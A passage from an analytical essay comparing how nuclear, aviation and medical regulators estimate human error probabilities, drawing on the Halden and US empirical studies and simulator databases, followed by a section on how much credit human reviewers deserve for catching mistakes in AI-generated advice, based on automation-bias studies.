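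The agencies differ more over what the figure is for. A nuclear risk assessment may contain 100 or more human failure events, and plant managers use it largely to decide which of them deserve attention. Estimates wrong by a factor of three can still be useful for this purpose. An aircraft manufacturer would have to compare the estimated rate of a single failure with a limit of one in a billion flight hours, and an error of a factor of three could decide whether the design passes.

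But the NRC uses thresholds too. It grades inspection findings by how much they raise the estimated frequency of core damage, and the boundaries between its grades are a factor of ten apart. If one operator action dominates a finding, a tenfold error in the probability that the operator fails can move the finding by a grade. *IDHEAS-ECA Evaluations of SPAR Model Human Failure Events* (Smith, 2025) describes how NRC staff used the agency's newer method to re-estimate the probabilities of several of the most important human failures in its risk models. The staff checked how the new values affected the estimated core damage frequency, and worked through two hypothetical cases to see how the values could change a regulatory decision.

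To rank risks, analysts therefore need estimates that put human failures in roughly the right order, but to apply a threshold they also need the values to be right.

### Predictions compared with real crews

In an early test in the 1990s, Kirwan, who later helped to develop CARA, gave 30 assessors 30 tasks whose real error rates were known. Each assessor used one of three methods, including THERP and HEART. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% within a factor of three. The inaccurate estimates tended to be too high.

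That is poor accuracy for applying a threshold, and it is not especially good for ranking tasks. If estimation errors are that large and independent, two tasks whose true error probabilities differ tenfold will be ranked in the wrong order about 22% of the time. The ranking would be more reliable if an assessor who overestimated one task tended to overestimate the other.

In 2006 the NRC reviewed ten methods in *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, partly in response to complaints that practitioners were inconsistent. It compared the methods with its own guidance. This comparison could show whether a method covered the right subjects, but not whether its estimates were accurate.

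A much larger test took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy version and a hard one in which some instruments failed. Thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research bodies estimated the probabilities of 15 human failures without seeing the crews perform. The staff who analyzed the crews' performance did not know the predictions. The NRC published the overall results in 2014 as *The International HRA Empirical Study*.

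One accident was a leak of reactor coolant into a steam generator. The other was a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, which required crews to use feed and bleed. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews produced usable results for the second accident.

| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed | How the predictions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator, with radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 | Many too low |
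| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out, with false level readings | 7 of 10 | Most above 0.1, but many still too low |
| Having missed that deadline, start it before core damage | 0 of 7 | Many too high |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out, in the easy version | 0 of 10 | Mostly reasonable |

Even after the organizers set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each action, the analysts' remaining estimates differed by up to about a hundredfold for the leak and about tenfold or slightly more for the loss of water. Taken together, the estimates ranked the four hardest actions in the leak scenarios correctly, but individual teams often got the order wrong, and some gave nearly the same probability to actions of very different difficulty.

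Some of the teams that were too optimistic about the hardest actions had not considered how hard it would be to diagnose the problem. The others had described the difficulties well but then chosen a number that did not reflect them.

The third row of the table shows an error in the other direction. Most teams used the THERP dependence formulas, which assume that one failure makes the next more likely. But all seven crews that missed the first deadline met the second. The NRC suggested that analysts allow for new information and changing conditions as an accident develops, and concluded that every method needed a significantly better treatment of dependence. In November 2025 the NRC was still asking for comments on its replacement, in a notice titled *Research Information Letter Report*.

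### The same method in different hands

Almost every team in the Halden study used a different method, so the study could not show how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by giving each of four methods to at least two teams. The nine teams could visit the American plant, interview its trainers and watch a crew in the simulator, as analysts normally would. Four crews then went through three accident scenarios.

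The predictions were better this time. In most cases, the estimates rose with the difficulty of the action, and teams using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other. However, three of the four methods seemed to underestimate the hardest action, which no crew completed in time. For the easiest action, the nine estimates differed by about a factor of 1,000.

Some of the agreement was also accidental. Teams with similar totals had often reached them for different reasons, so they would have recommended different improvements to the plant. For one action, one team estimated the chance of error in 14 steps and another in two. Two other teams asked the plant's trainers about the hardest action, and one concluded that the crews' experience would help them, while the other thought the crews' training was inadequate.

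The estimates agreed unusually well for one action. Eight of the nine were well within a factor of ten of each other, and two teams gave exactly the same figure. But no crew had to perform the action, because every crew shut the reactor down by hand before the situation arose, so nobody can say whether any of the estimates was right. This case is a caution for reviewers who take agreement between analysts as a sign of accuracy.

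Both studies covered control room actions during accidents at full power, and many of the scenarios were harder than those in a typical risk assessment. The studies provide little evidence about maintenance errors or work elsewhere in the plant.

### Three thousand trials without an error

Testing a few crews can show that an estimated failure rate for a hard action is far too low. If analysts predict a failure rate of 1% and seven crews out of ten fail, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. Testing so few crews is less informative for easy actions. When all 14 crews succeeded, the NRC calculated that the true probability of failure could plausibly lie between about 0.0001 and 0.13. Two estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000 could both be consistent with that result.

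The formula used earlier for medical devices also gives *n*, the number of error-free trials needed to support a claim that the error rate is below *p* with 95% confidence:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The last column of the table assumes that a simulator runs 1,000 trials a year, or four each working day.

| Claimed error rate | Error-free trials needed | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
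| Below 0.1 | 29 | About a week and a half |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | Under four months |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | Three years |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | Thirty years |

Even these figures are optimistic. There are not 2,995 crews to test, so the same crews would have to repeat the action until it was routine, and the result would no longer show how people perform in a rare emergency. The test would also reject many crews whose error rate is within the limit. If their true error rate were 0.0005, half the limit, they would make at least one error in 2,995 trials 78% of the time.

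Most of the probabilities that matter for thresholds in a nuclear risk assessment are too small to confirm by testing. The FAA is right if it means that no manufacturer could demonstrate a crew error rate of 1 in 10,000 by testing pilots. The NRC does not claim otherwise, and its methods depend on other kinds of evidence.

### What the simulator databases have yielded

Nuclear operators train regularly in simulators, and records of that training are one source of evidence about human error. The NRC sponsors a system called SACADA for collecting them. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes the system as serving both operator training and the estimation of error probabilities. Trainers list the responses they expect from a crew, then record whether the crew gave each one and under what conditions. In a Korean system, HuREX, specialists review videos and logs of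 simulator sessions.

One SACADA data set contains 25,784 crew performances spread over 2,014 different tasks, or about 13 per task. To reach 2,995 trials, an analyst would have to pool more than 230 tasks and assume that they were alike in every relevant way.

The databases are more informative about why crews fail than about how often. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) gives an example in which 14 crews had to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. No other alarms were lit and nothing appeared likely to distract them, but one crew missed it. One failure in 14 is compatible with any error rate from about 0.2% to 34%, but the example is still useful because it shows that no procedure had told the crews to look. Across the SACADA data, crews that missed a signal had mostly been relying on their own alertness, whereas the signals in a risk assessment are typically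 ones that a procedure tells operators to check. Applying the miss rate from one situation to the other could therefore produce a badly wrong estimate.

The NRC has made part of the SACADA data public, covering records up to March 2019, so outsiders can check some of this work. It also released a new report on its wider database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (January 2025), and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (July 2025).

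Large gaps remain. Chang reports that early comparisons found unexplained differences, too large to ignore, between simulator data and other records, such as those from maintenance. Little information was available on how long tasks take outside the control room, and the NRC's newer method lacked guidance on how to put a numerical range around its results. The contents list of the NRC's 2021 report on the underlying approach, *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, includes validation of the model for calculating probabilities among the areas needing further research.

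### Estimating errors too rare to observe

Analysts estimate small error probabilities mainly by dividing an action into parts that fail more often. Suppose an operator selects the wrong pump once in 20 attempts, and a supervisor overlooks that mistake once in 50. The chance of a wrong selection that goes unnoticed is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Supporting the two larger figures would take 59 and 149 error-free trials, or 208 altogether, instead of the 2,995 needed to support 0.001 directly.

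Testing the operator and supervisor separately can replace a longer test only if the supervisor is tested under the conditions that led to the operator's mistake. If the same label misled both, the THERP formula for high dependence would raise the supervisor's miss rate from 2% to 51%, and the mistake would go uncaught about 25 times as often. The shorter tests therefore rely on an assumption about how the two people's errors are related, and the Halden results suggest that such assumptions are among the weakest in the field.

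The assumed distribution of response times can matter just as much. In the earlier feed-and-bleed example, the crew needed about 20 minutes and had 35, and a normal distribution gave a 1.9% chance of running out of time. Chang reports that recorded response times generally fit a lognormal distribution better, which has a longer tail of slow crews. Suppose the median is still 20 minutes, the limit is exactly 35, and the slowest 5% of crews take at least twice the median. The chance of running out of time is then about 9%. In the most scattered data Chang cites, that multiple is about six, which would raise the chance to about 30%. That figure would be too high for this purpose, because some of the slow crews had first made a mistake, which the NRC's method counts separately.

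Analysts use judgment where data are lacking. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007) compared three methods then in use. In ATHEANA, developed for the NRC, a group that may include operators, trainers and engineers agrees on a probability for the particular accident. In SPAR-H, analysts start from a standard value and adjust it for eight performance shaping factors. The industry's software combines five older methods. More recently, the NRC had a structured panel estimate the probabilities for a method covering accidents at full power.

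Experts can account for circumstances that no database covers. But they rarely find out whether an error probability they estimated at 0.001 should have been 0.01, so they cannot learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. The regulator ends up with a figure that looks like a measurement but is partly expert judgment.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

The best argument for a rough number is that analysts have to show what their conclusion depends on when they produce one. For the hardest action in the American study, changing a time estimate from 7 minutes to 9 raised the probability of failure under one method from 0.01 to 1. That result is useless as a measurement, but it lets a reviewer see that the whole case depends on two minutes, which somebody can time. If the analysts had written only that the crew would have barely enough time, the reviewer might have missed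 how small a change would turn success into failure.

A numerical estimate also lets a company compare remedies. A plant that can afford either a clearer alarm or an extra operator needs some idea of how much each would help. The estimates do not have to be accurate for this if the same analyst makes both and is likely to be wrong in the same direction each time.

The objection that numbers give false precision is well supported. Given the results of Kirwan's test and the two simulator studies, an estimated error probability of 0.03 is not clearly different from one of 0.02. Estimates of small probabilities warrant even less confidence, because the evidence that could correct them is weakest.

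A company can also adjust a number until it passes, without doing anything plainly dishonest. In the American study, two teams using SPAR-H had to account for the same misleading instrument. One counted it as added task complexity, which can multiply the estimated probability of error by up to 5. The other counted it as a fault in the display, which can multiply it by up to 50. Forester and colleagues considered both choices reasonable, so a company that needed a lower estimate to pass could choose the first and defend it.

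A company that tried three methods on each action and submitted the lowest result would be hard to catch. A regulator cannot prevent this by requiring a method known to be cautious, because the NRC found that none of the methods in the Halden study gave consistently high or low results. It warned against assuming that a particular method always errs on the safe side. Regulators could make selective reporting harder by having the company name its method in advance, or by making their own estimate, as NRC staff do for inspection findings.

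The alternative to estimating human error is often to assume that people will succeed. When crews at Halden had false level readings, most teams estimating the chance of failure put it above 0.1, and the observed rate was 0.7. Those estimates were poor, but assuming success would have put the probability of failure at 0. Boeing's assumption about 737 MAX pilots was also too optimistic, and no numerical estimate drew attention to the error.

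The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, which would not automatically have given those crews full credit. It expects a manufacturer to show that the crew will receive a reliable warning, and false level readings would fail that check, but only if someone had thought of them. Analysts who calculate a probability also have to think of that combination of failures, and the calculation does not guarantee that they will.

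On balance, the evidence favors asking for a rough number, provided that the regulator treats it as a range. In the earlier example of the plant that loses its normal cooling, a human error probability of 0.05 gave five core-damage accidents in a million years. If the true probability could be ten times lower or higher, the result runs from 0.5 to 50. If the limit were 100 accidents in a million years, the plant would pass throughout that range, so there would be no reason to argue about the estimate. If the limit were 10, the estimate could not show whether the plant met it, and the plant would have to change the design or find better evidence, such as a timed demonstration.

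This does not fully answer the FDA's concern that a manufacturer will use a low estimate to excuse a dangerous flaw. A regulator could guard against that by using high estimates to require redesigns but never accepting a low estimate as a reason to avoid one. Manufacturers would then fix some flaws that would rarely have hurt anyone, a drawback the FDA already accepts.

### How much the fields themselves differ

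Differences between the industries explain part of the split. A nuclear plant has a small number of licensed crews who follow written procedures and train in a simulator of their own control room, and analysts can interview them and watch them work. An infusion pump may have thousands of users, from intensive care nurses to relatives at home, and an error estimate for one group could be useless for another. The NRC can therefore reasonably expect more from an estimate than the FDA does.

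At Halden, however, nuclear crews with the same training and procedures handled the same simulated accident in very different ways. The NRC concluded that analysts should not assume that good procedures will keep most crews' behavior within narrow bounds.

Aviation fits this explanation less well. Airline pilots are also licensed, follow checklists and train regularly in realistic simulators, and there are far more of them than reactor operators. If these conditions decided the matter, the FAA should find crew error at least as easy to estimate as the NRC finds operator error. Two other differences seem more important. An aircraft manufacturer seeks approval for a design that many airlines will fly with crews it doesn't know, while a nuclear plant can study its own operators. And a limit of one in a billion flight hours is so low that an honest estimate of human error would often exceed it.

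The agencies also apply their approaches less consistently than they would if they disagreed on principle. The NRC accepts a time margin instead of a probability for some actions during fires. The FDA has the makers of some imaging software measure how often readers miss cancers. In both cases, the agency chose a kind of evidence it could realistically get.

Regulation partly determines how much data is available. American utilities have long been reluctant to record and share human failures, which can reflect badly on the operator or the company. The NRC collects simulator data because its commissioners told the staff to improve the evidence behind its estimates. Aircraft manufacturers have less reason to build a similar database, since the FAA does not ask for the error estimates it would support.

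## How much credit a human check deserves when the advice comes from AI

Rules on crediting operators mostly assume that people work from instruments. An operator who sees the water level falling has to work out why, and can check a second gauge. Software that recommends closing a particular valve also supplies the conclusion, and a wrong recommendation may look just like a right one. To succeed, the operator has to reject wrong advice instead of acting on it as they would on an alarm.

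The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* explains that people tend to start from an AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so their decisions are not independent of the AI. Under the nuclear formula for high dependence, a person who would miss 5% of errors when checking independently would miss about 53% of the AI's errors.

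Suppose the software is wrong once in 100 cases, or 100 times in 10,000. If people catch 95% of its errors, 5 cases in 10,000 go wrong, and if they catch 60%, 40 go wrong. The estimated risk in the safety case is therefore eight times higher at the lower catch rate, yet few regulators ask for that rate. To make up the difference by improving the software alone, its developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 800.

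*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper for a conference on probabilistic safety assessment, centers on the question "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Stein focuses mainly on regulators and analysts who use AI to review safety documents, and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from this kind of review. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Doctors with bad advice

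In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half had access to error-free suggestions, while the other half had access to suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

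The second group's 76.1% includes the three cases with good suggestions. If the group did as well as the first on those, it got about 62% of the other three right, or about 54% using the trial's adjusted difference. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from not receiving good advice on those three cases rather than from following bad advice.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the results to software that is wrong once in 100 cases.

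| Readers' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Wrong advice not corrected, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55 |

Even the very experienced readers fell short of the 60% in the earlier comparison. Some of their errors would probably have happened anyway, since they got almost a fifth of the ratings wrong even when the suggestion was right.

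People may also recognize a problem and still follow the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which trainee doctors saw some wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A test that scored only the classification would have counted those cases as successes.

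All of these experiments used far more wrong advice than one case in 100, because researchers need enough mistakes to count. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency care, made three of every 12 recommendations wrong. That many mistakes may make people suspicious. Stein warns that in ordinary use, high reliability can train people to accept output with minimal scrutiny. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard expressed a similar concern that people may oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If the software's error rate halved from one in 100 but the catch rate fell from 95% to 60%, uncaught mistakes would rise from 5 to 20 in 10,000 cases.

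### Where people checked well

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, AI improved participants' performance overall, but they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell. It did seem to make them more severe. Stein cites rates of 6% to 11% for such errors from older medical studies. These rates exclude cases in which the person was wrong to begin with and the AI did not help.

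In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. With effects of that size, the software would improve average accuracy even if it were wrong in 70% of cases, so an average gain in a reader study is a poor measure of how well people catch mistakes.

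*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public's 9.0% is 143 cases among 1,592 people, so it would understate how often people follow wrong advice if only some of them had received it. The experiment did not test whether people overlook dangers when the software gives no warning.

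One explanation for the mixed results is that many experiments give people little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. This explanation doesn't fit the Pakistani trial, which tested physicians on diagnosis, although the patients were fictional.

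It may also matter whether people see the AI's answer before giving their own. The radiography participants answered first, so they had a judgment of their own to defend. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be averaged into a standard catch rate. But they show that a company cannot assume that its reviewers catch 95% of errors just because they are qualified. Regulators could respond in four ways, which lead to very different figures for software that is wrong once in 100 cases.

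| Rule | Uncaught mistakes assumed, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Give no credit for the check | 100 |
| Cap the credit at a factor of 10 | 10 or more |
| Measure the catch rate | 40 if it is 60%, 5 if it is 95% |
| Rely on design and training | No figure |

### Giving no credit

None of the nuclear, aviation or medical regulators appears to refuse all credit for human checks of AI advice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates chemical plants and refineries, does refuse credit for some human checks of conventional equipment. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that an operator counts as a separate layer of protection only if the check is independent of the other layers. HSE would not give this credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor and display, or if other demands on the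 operator's time made the check unreliable. By the same reasoning, an operator who checked an AI recommendation using only the data it was based on would earn no credit.

Part of HFES's case supports this rule, though HFES does not propose it. HFES argues that users often cannot tell when an AI system is failing, so developers should be liable for the system's performance.

If regulators gave no credit for the human check, the software would have to be safe enough on its own or have an automatic backup. The safety case would then not depend on habits that can change after approval. But this rule would discount the real, if uneven, protection that human checks provide, and companies would have less reason to pay for good ones. Useful software that is safe enough only with a human check might never reach the market.

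Even giving a human check no credit can be too optimistic, because people can make the result worse. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

### The cap on alarms

Chemical companies often count on an operator to respond to an alarm, for example by closing a valve before a tank overflows. If an overflow would otherwise happen once in 10 years and the company takes a credit of 10 for the operator's response, the estimate falls to once in 100 years. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in 10. It considers 1 in 100 the lowest failure probability achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

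HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for its inspectors, treats an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity safety function if their credit is 10 or less. Above 10, it treats them as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a much more demanding engineering standard, IEC 61511. Chambers notes that IEC 61511 also limits the ordinary control system to a credit of less than 10 as a layer of protection, and that one industry definition of that control system includes the operator's actions.

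The limit applies to the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, says that a credit above 10 requires the entire function, including the operator, to fail less than once in 10 times. In the example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, ordinary control hardware alone contributes a failure probability of 0.045. Combined with an operator who fails once in 10 times, that gives

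$$1 - (1 - 0.045)(1 - 0.1) \approx 0.14$$

or a credit of about 7. A typical operator therefore cannot exceed the cap, and may not reach it.

Companies can claim more credit for a human check if they produce more evidence. *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component* (Derbyshire, 2023) describes an industry body's minimum requirements for including an operator in a system that prevents fuel tanks from overflowing. SIL 1 is the lowest of four safety integrity levels and begins where the cap ends. The requirements cover system architecture, human factors, communication and alarm management.

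A similar cap on checks of AI advice would be simple to apply and would stop a company from claiming 99% based on an optimistic analysis. Chambers reports that optimistic claims are a particular problem for human reliability. Like the alarm rule, a cap could also let companies with better evidence claim more.

The main difficulty is choosing the number. A credit of 10 means that people catch 90% of the AI's mistakes, while a catch rate of 60% justifies a credit of only 2.5. The very experienced mammogram readers would justify about 1.8. The alarm figure is the rate at which operators fail to act on a genuine warning, and there is no reason to expect people to miss bad advice at the same rate. HSE also cites industry guidance that the response to a safety-related alarm should be simple, obvious and "invariant". The response to AI advice cannot be invariant, because the checker should sometimes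 accept the advice and sometimes reject it. On the evidence so far, a regulator could defend a default credit of 2 more easily than one of 10, and even 2 might be too high for inexperienced staff.

### Relying on design and training

Aviation regulators mostly take this approach, as does the FDA for many devices. Two pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, also favor it. Their *Artificial intelligence in civil aviation* calls for explainable systems, "calibrated trust" and training that preserves pilots' core skills. Doctors in London and flight safety specialists at Lufthansa have proposed combining minimum amounts of unaided practice for clinicians with performance monitoring, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026).

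Good design can raise the catch rate, whereas a cap only limits what a company may claim. Design work can also begin before anyone has data. Stein recommends that, for conclusions important to safety, a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's. This counters the reviewer's tendency to start from the AI's recommendation, but it loses much of the time the AI saves, so Stein would reserve it for cases where an uncaught mistake would have serious consequences.

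Sensible measures do not always work. The Pakistani physicians had already taken a course in evaluating AI output. Stein describes another study in which biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding a second reviewer may not help either. Stein cites evidence that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Training that exposes people to deliberate failures seems to work better than only warning them that failures are possible, but it does not eliminate automation bias.

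The software could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making a difficult treatment decision. They were right 62% of the time on their own and did significantly worse with inaccurate AI predictions. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The designers would have missed this increase if they had not measured both kinds of error.

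Even EASA, which relies heavily on design and training, warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough. Stein says the same of a signature at the end of an AI-generated review. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described people who could oversee self-driving vehicles but could not intervene in time to prevent a crash.

### Planting errors

Several organizations want evidence that people can catch AI mistakes. HFES recommends that operators of safety-critical AI demonstrate that they can detect its deficiencies and take over in time, even when distracted or less alert than usual. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but not measurement of how well people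 perform it. Stein would occasionally insert errors without warning and track how many of them reviewers catch, and how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations.

Airports already do something similar with the staff who examine X-ray images of baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports measure how well screeners detect threats by using threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or other threats to the X-ray images. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for this equipment. Under the version in force in January 2020, the system was not allowed to give any sign that a planted image was coming, and it had to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. After the screener responded or failed to respond, the system had to display a message identifying the planted image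 until the screener cleared it.

A similar message could make it safer to plant errors in AI advice during real work, a practice AESIA advises against. A hospital could reveal a planted dosing error before the order reached the pharmacy. It would still need a reliable safeguard in case the message failed to appear.

Seeding errors is the only one of the four options that measures the catch rate directly, and a regulator can use the result to decide how much credit a particular team deserves. But the result depends on which errors the testers plant. If they plant doses ten times too high, they will learn little about whether doctors notice a dose that is wrong only for patients with kidney disease. Planting errors often enough to measure the catch rate also makes errors more common, which may keep people more alert. That is a benefit while the planting continues, but the catch rate may fall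 if it stops.

Software updates are also a problem because they can change the mix of mistakes the software makes, and the catch rate depends on that mix. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. People catch all 90 obvious mistakes and half of the 10 subtle ones, so the catch rate is 95% and five mistakes get through. An update then eliminates only the obvious mistakes. If people still catch half of the subtle ones, the catch rate falls to 50%, even though the number of mistakes that get through is still five.

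| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes per 10,000 cases | 100 | 10 |
| Share that people catch | 95% | 50% |
| Uncaught mistakes, if people are equally alert | 5 | 5 |
| Uncaught mistakes predicted from the old catch rate | 5 | 0.5 |

The software is now ten times more accurate and its users are no less careful, but just as many mistakes get through. A company that kept using the old catch rate would underestimate the risk tenfold. If seeing so few mistakes made users less alert, and they caught only two of the ten the software still makes, eight would get through and the update would have made the operation more dangerous.

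HFES recommends new training each time the software changes, and the same reasoning applies to measuring how often people catch its mistakes. Repeating the old test would show whether people had become less alert, but the company would also have to plant the kinds of mistake that the new version makes. Demonstrating a catch rate of 95% takes at least 59 planted errors, so a company that updates its software every month might never finish one measurement before needing the next. After any update that changes the advice, a regulator could restore a low cap on credit until the company has tested its staff with the new version. The company would then have to decide whether each improvement was worth another round of tests.
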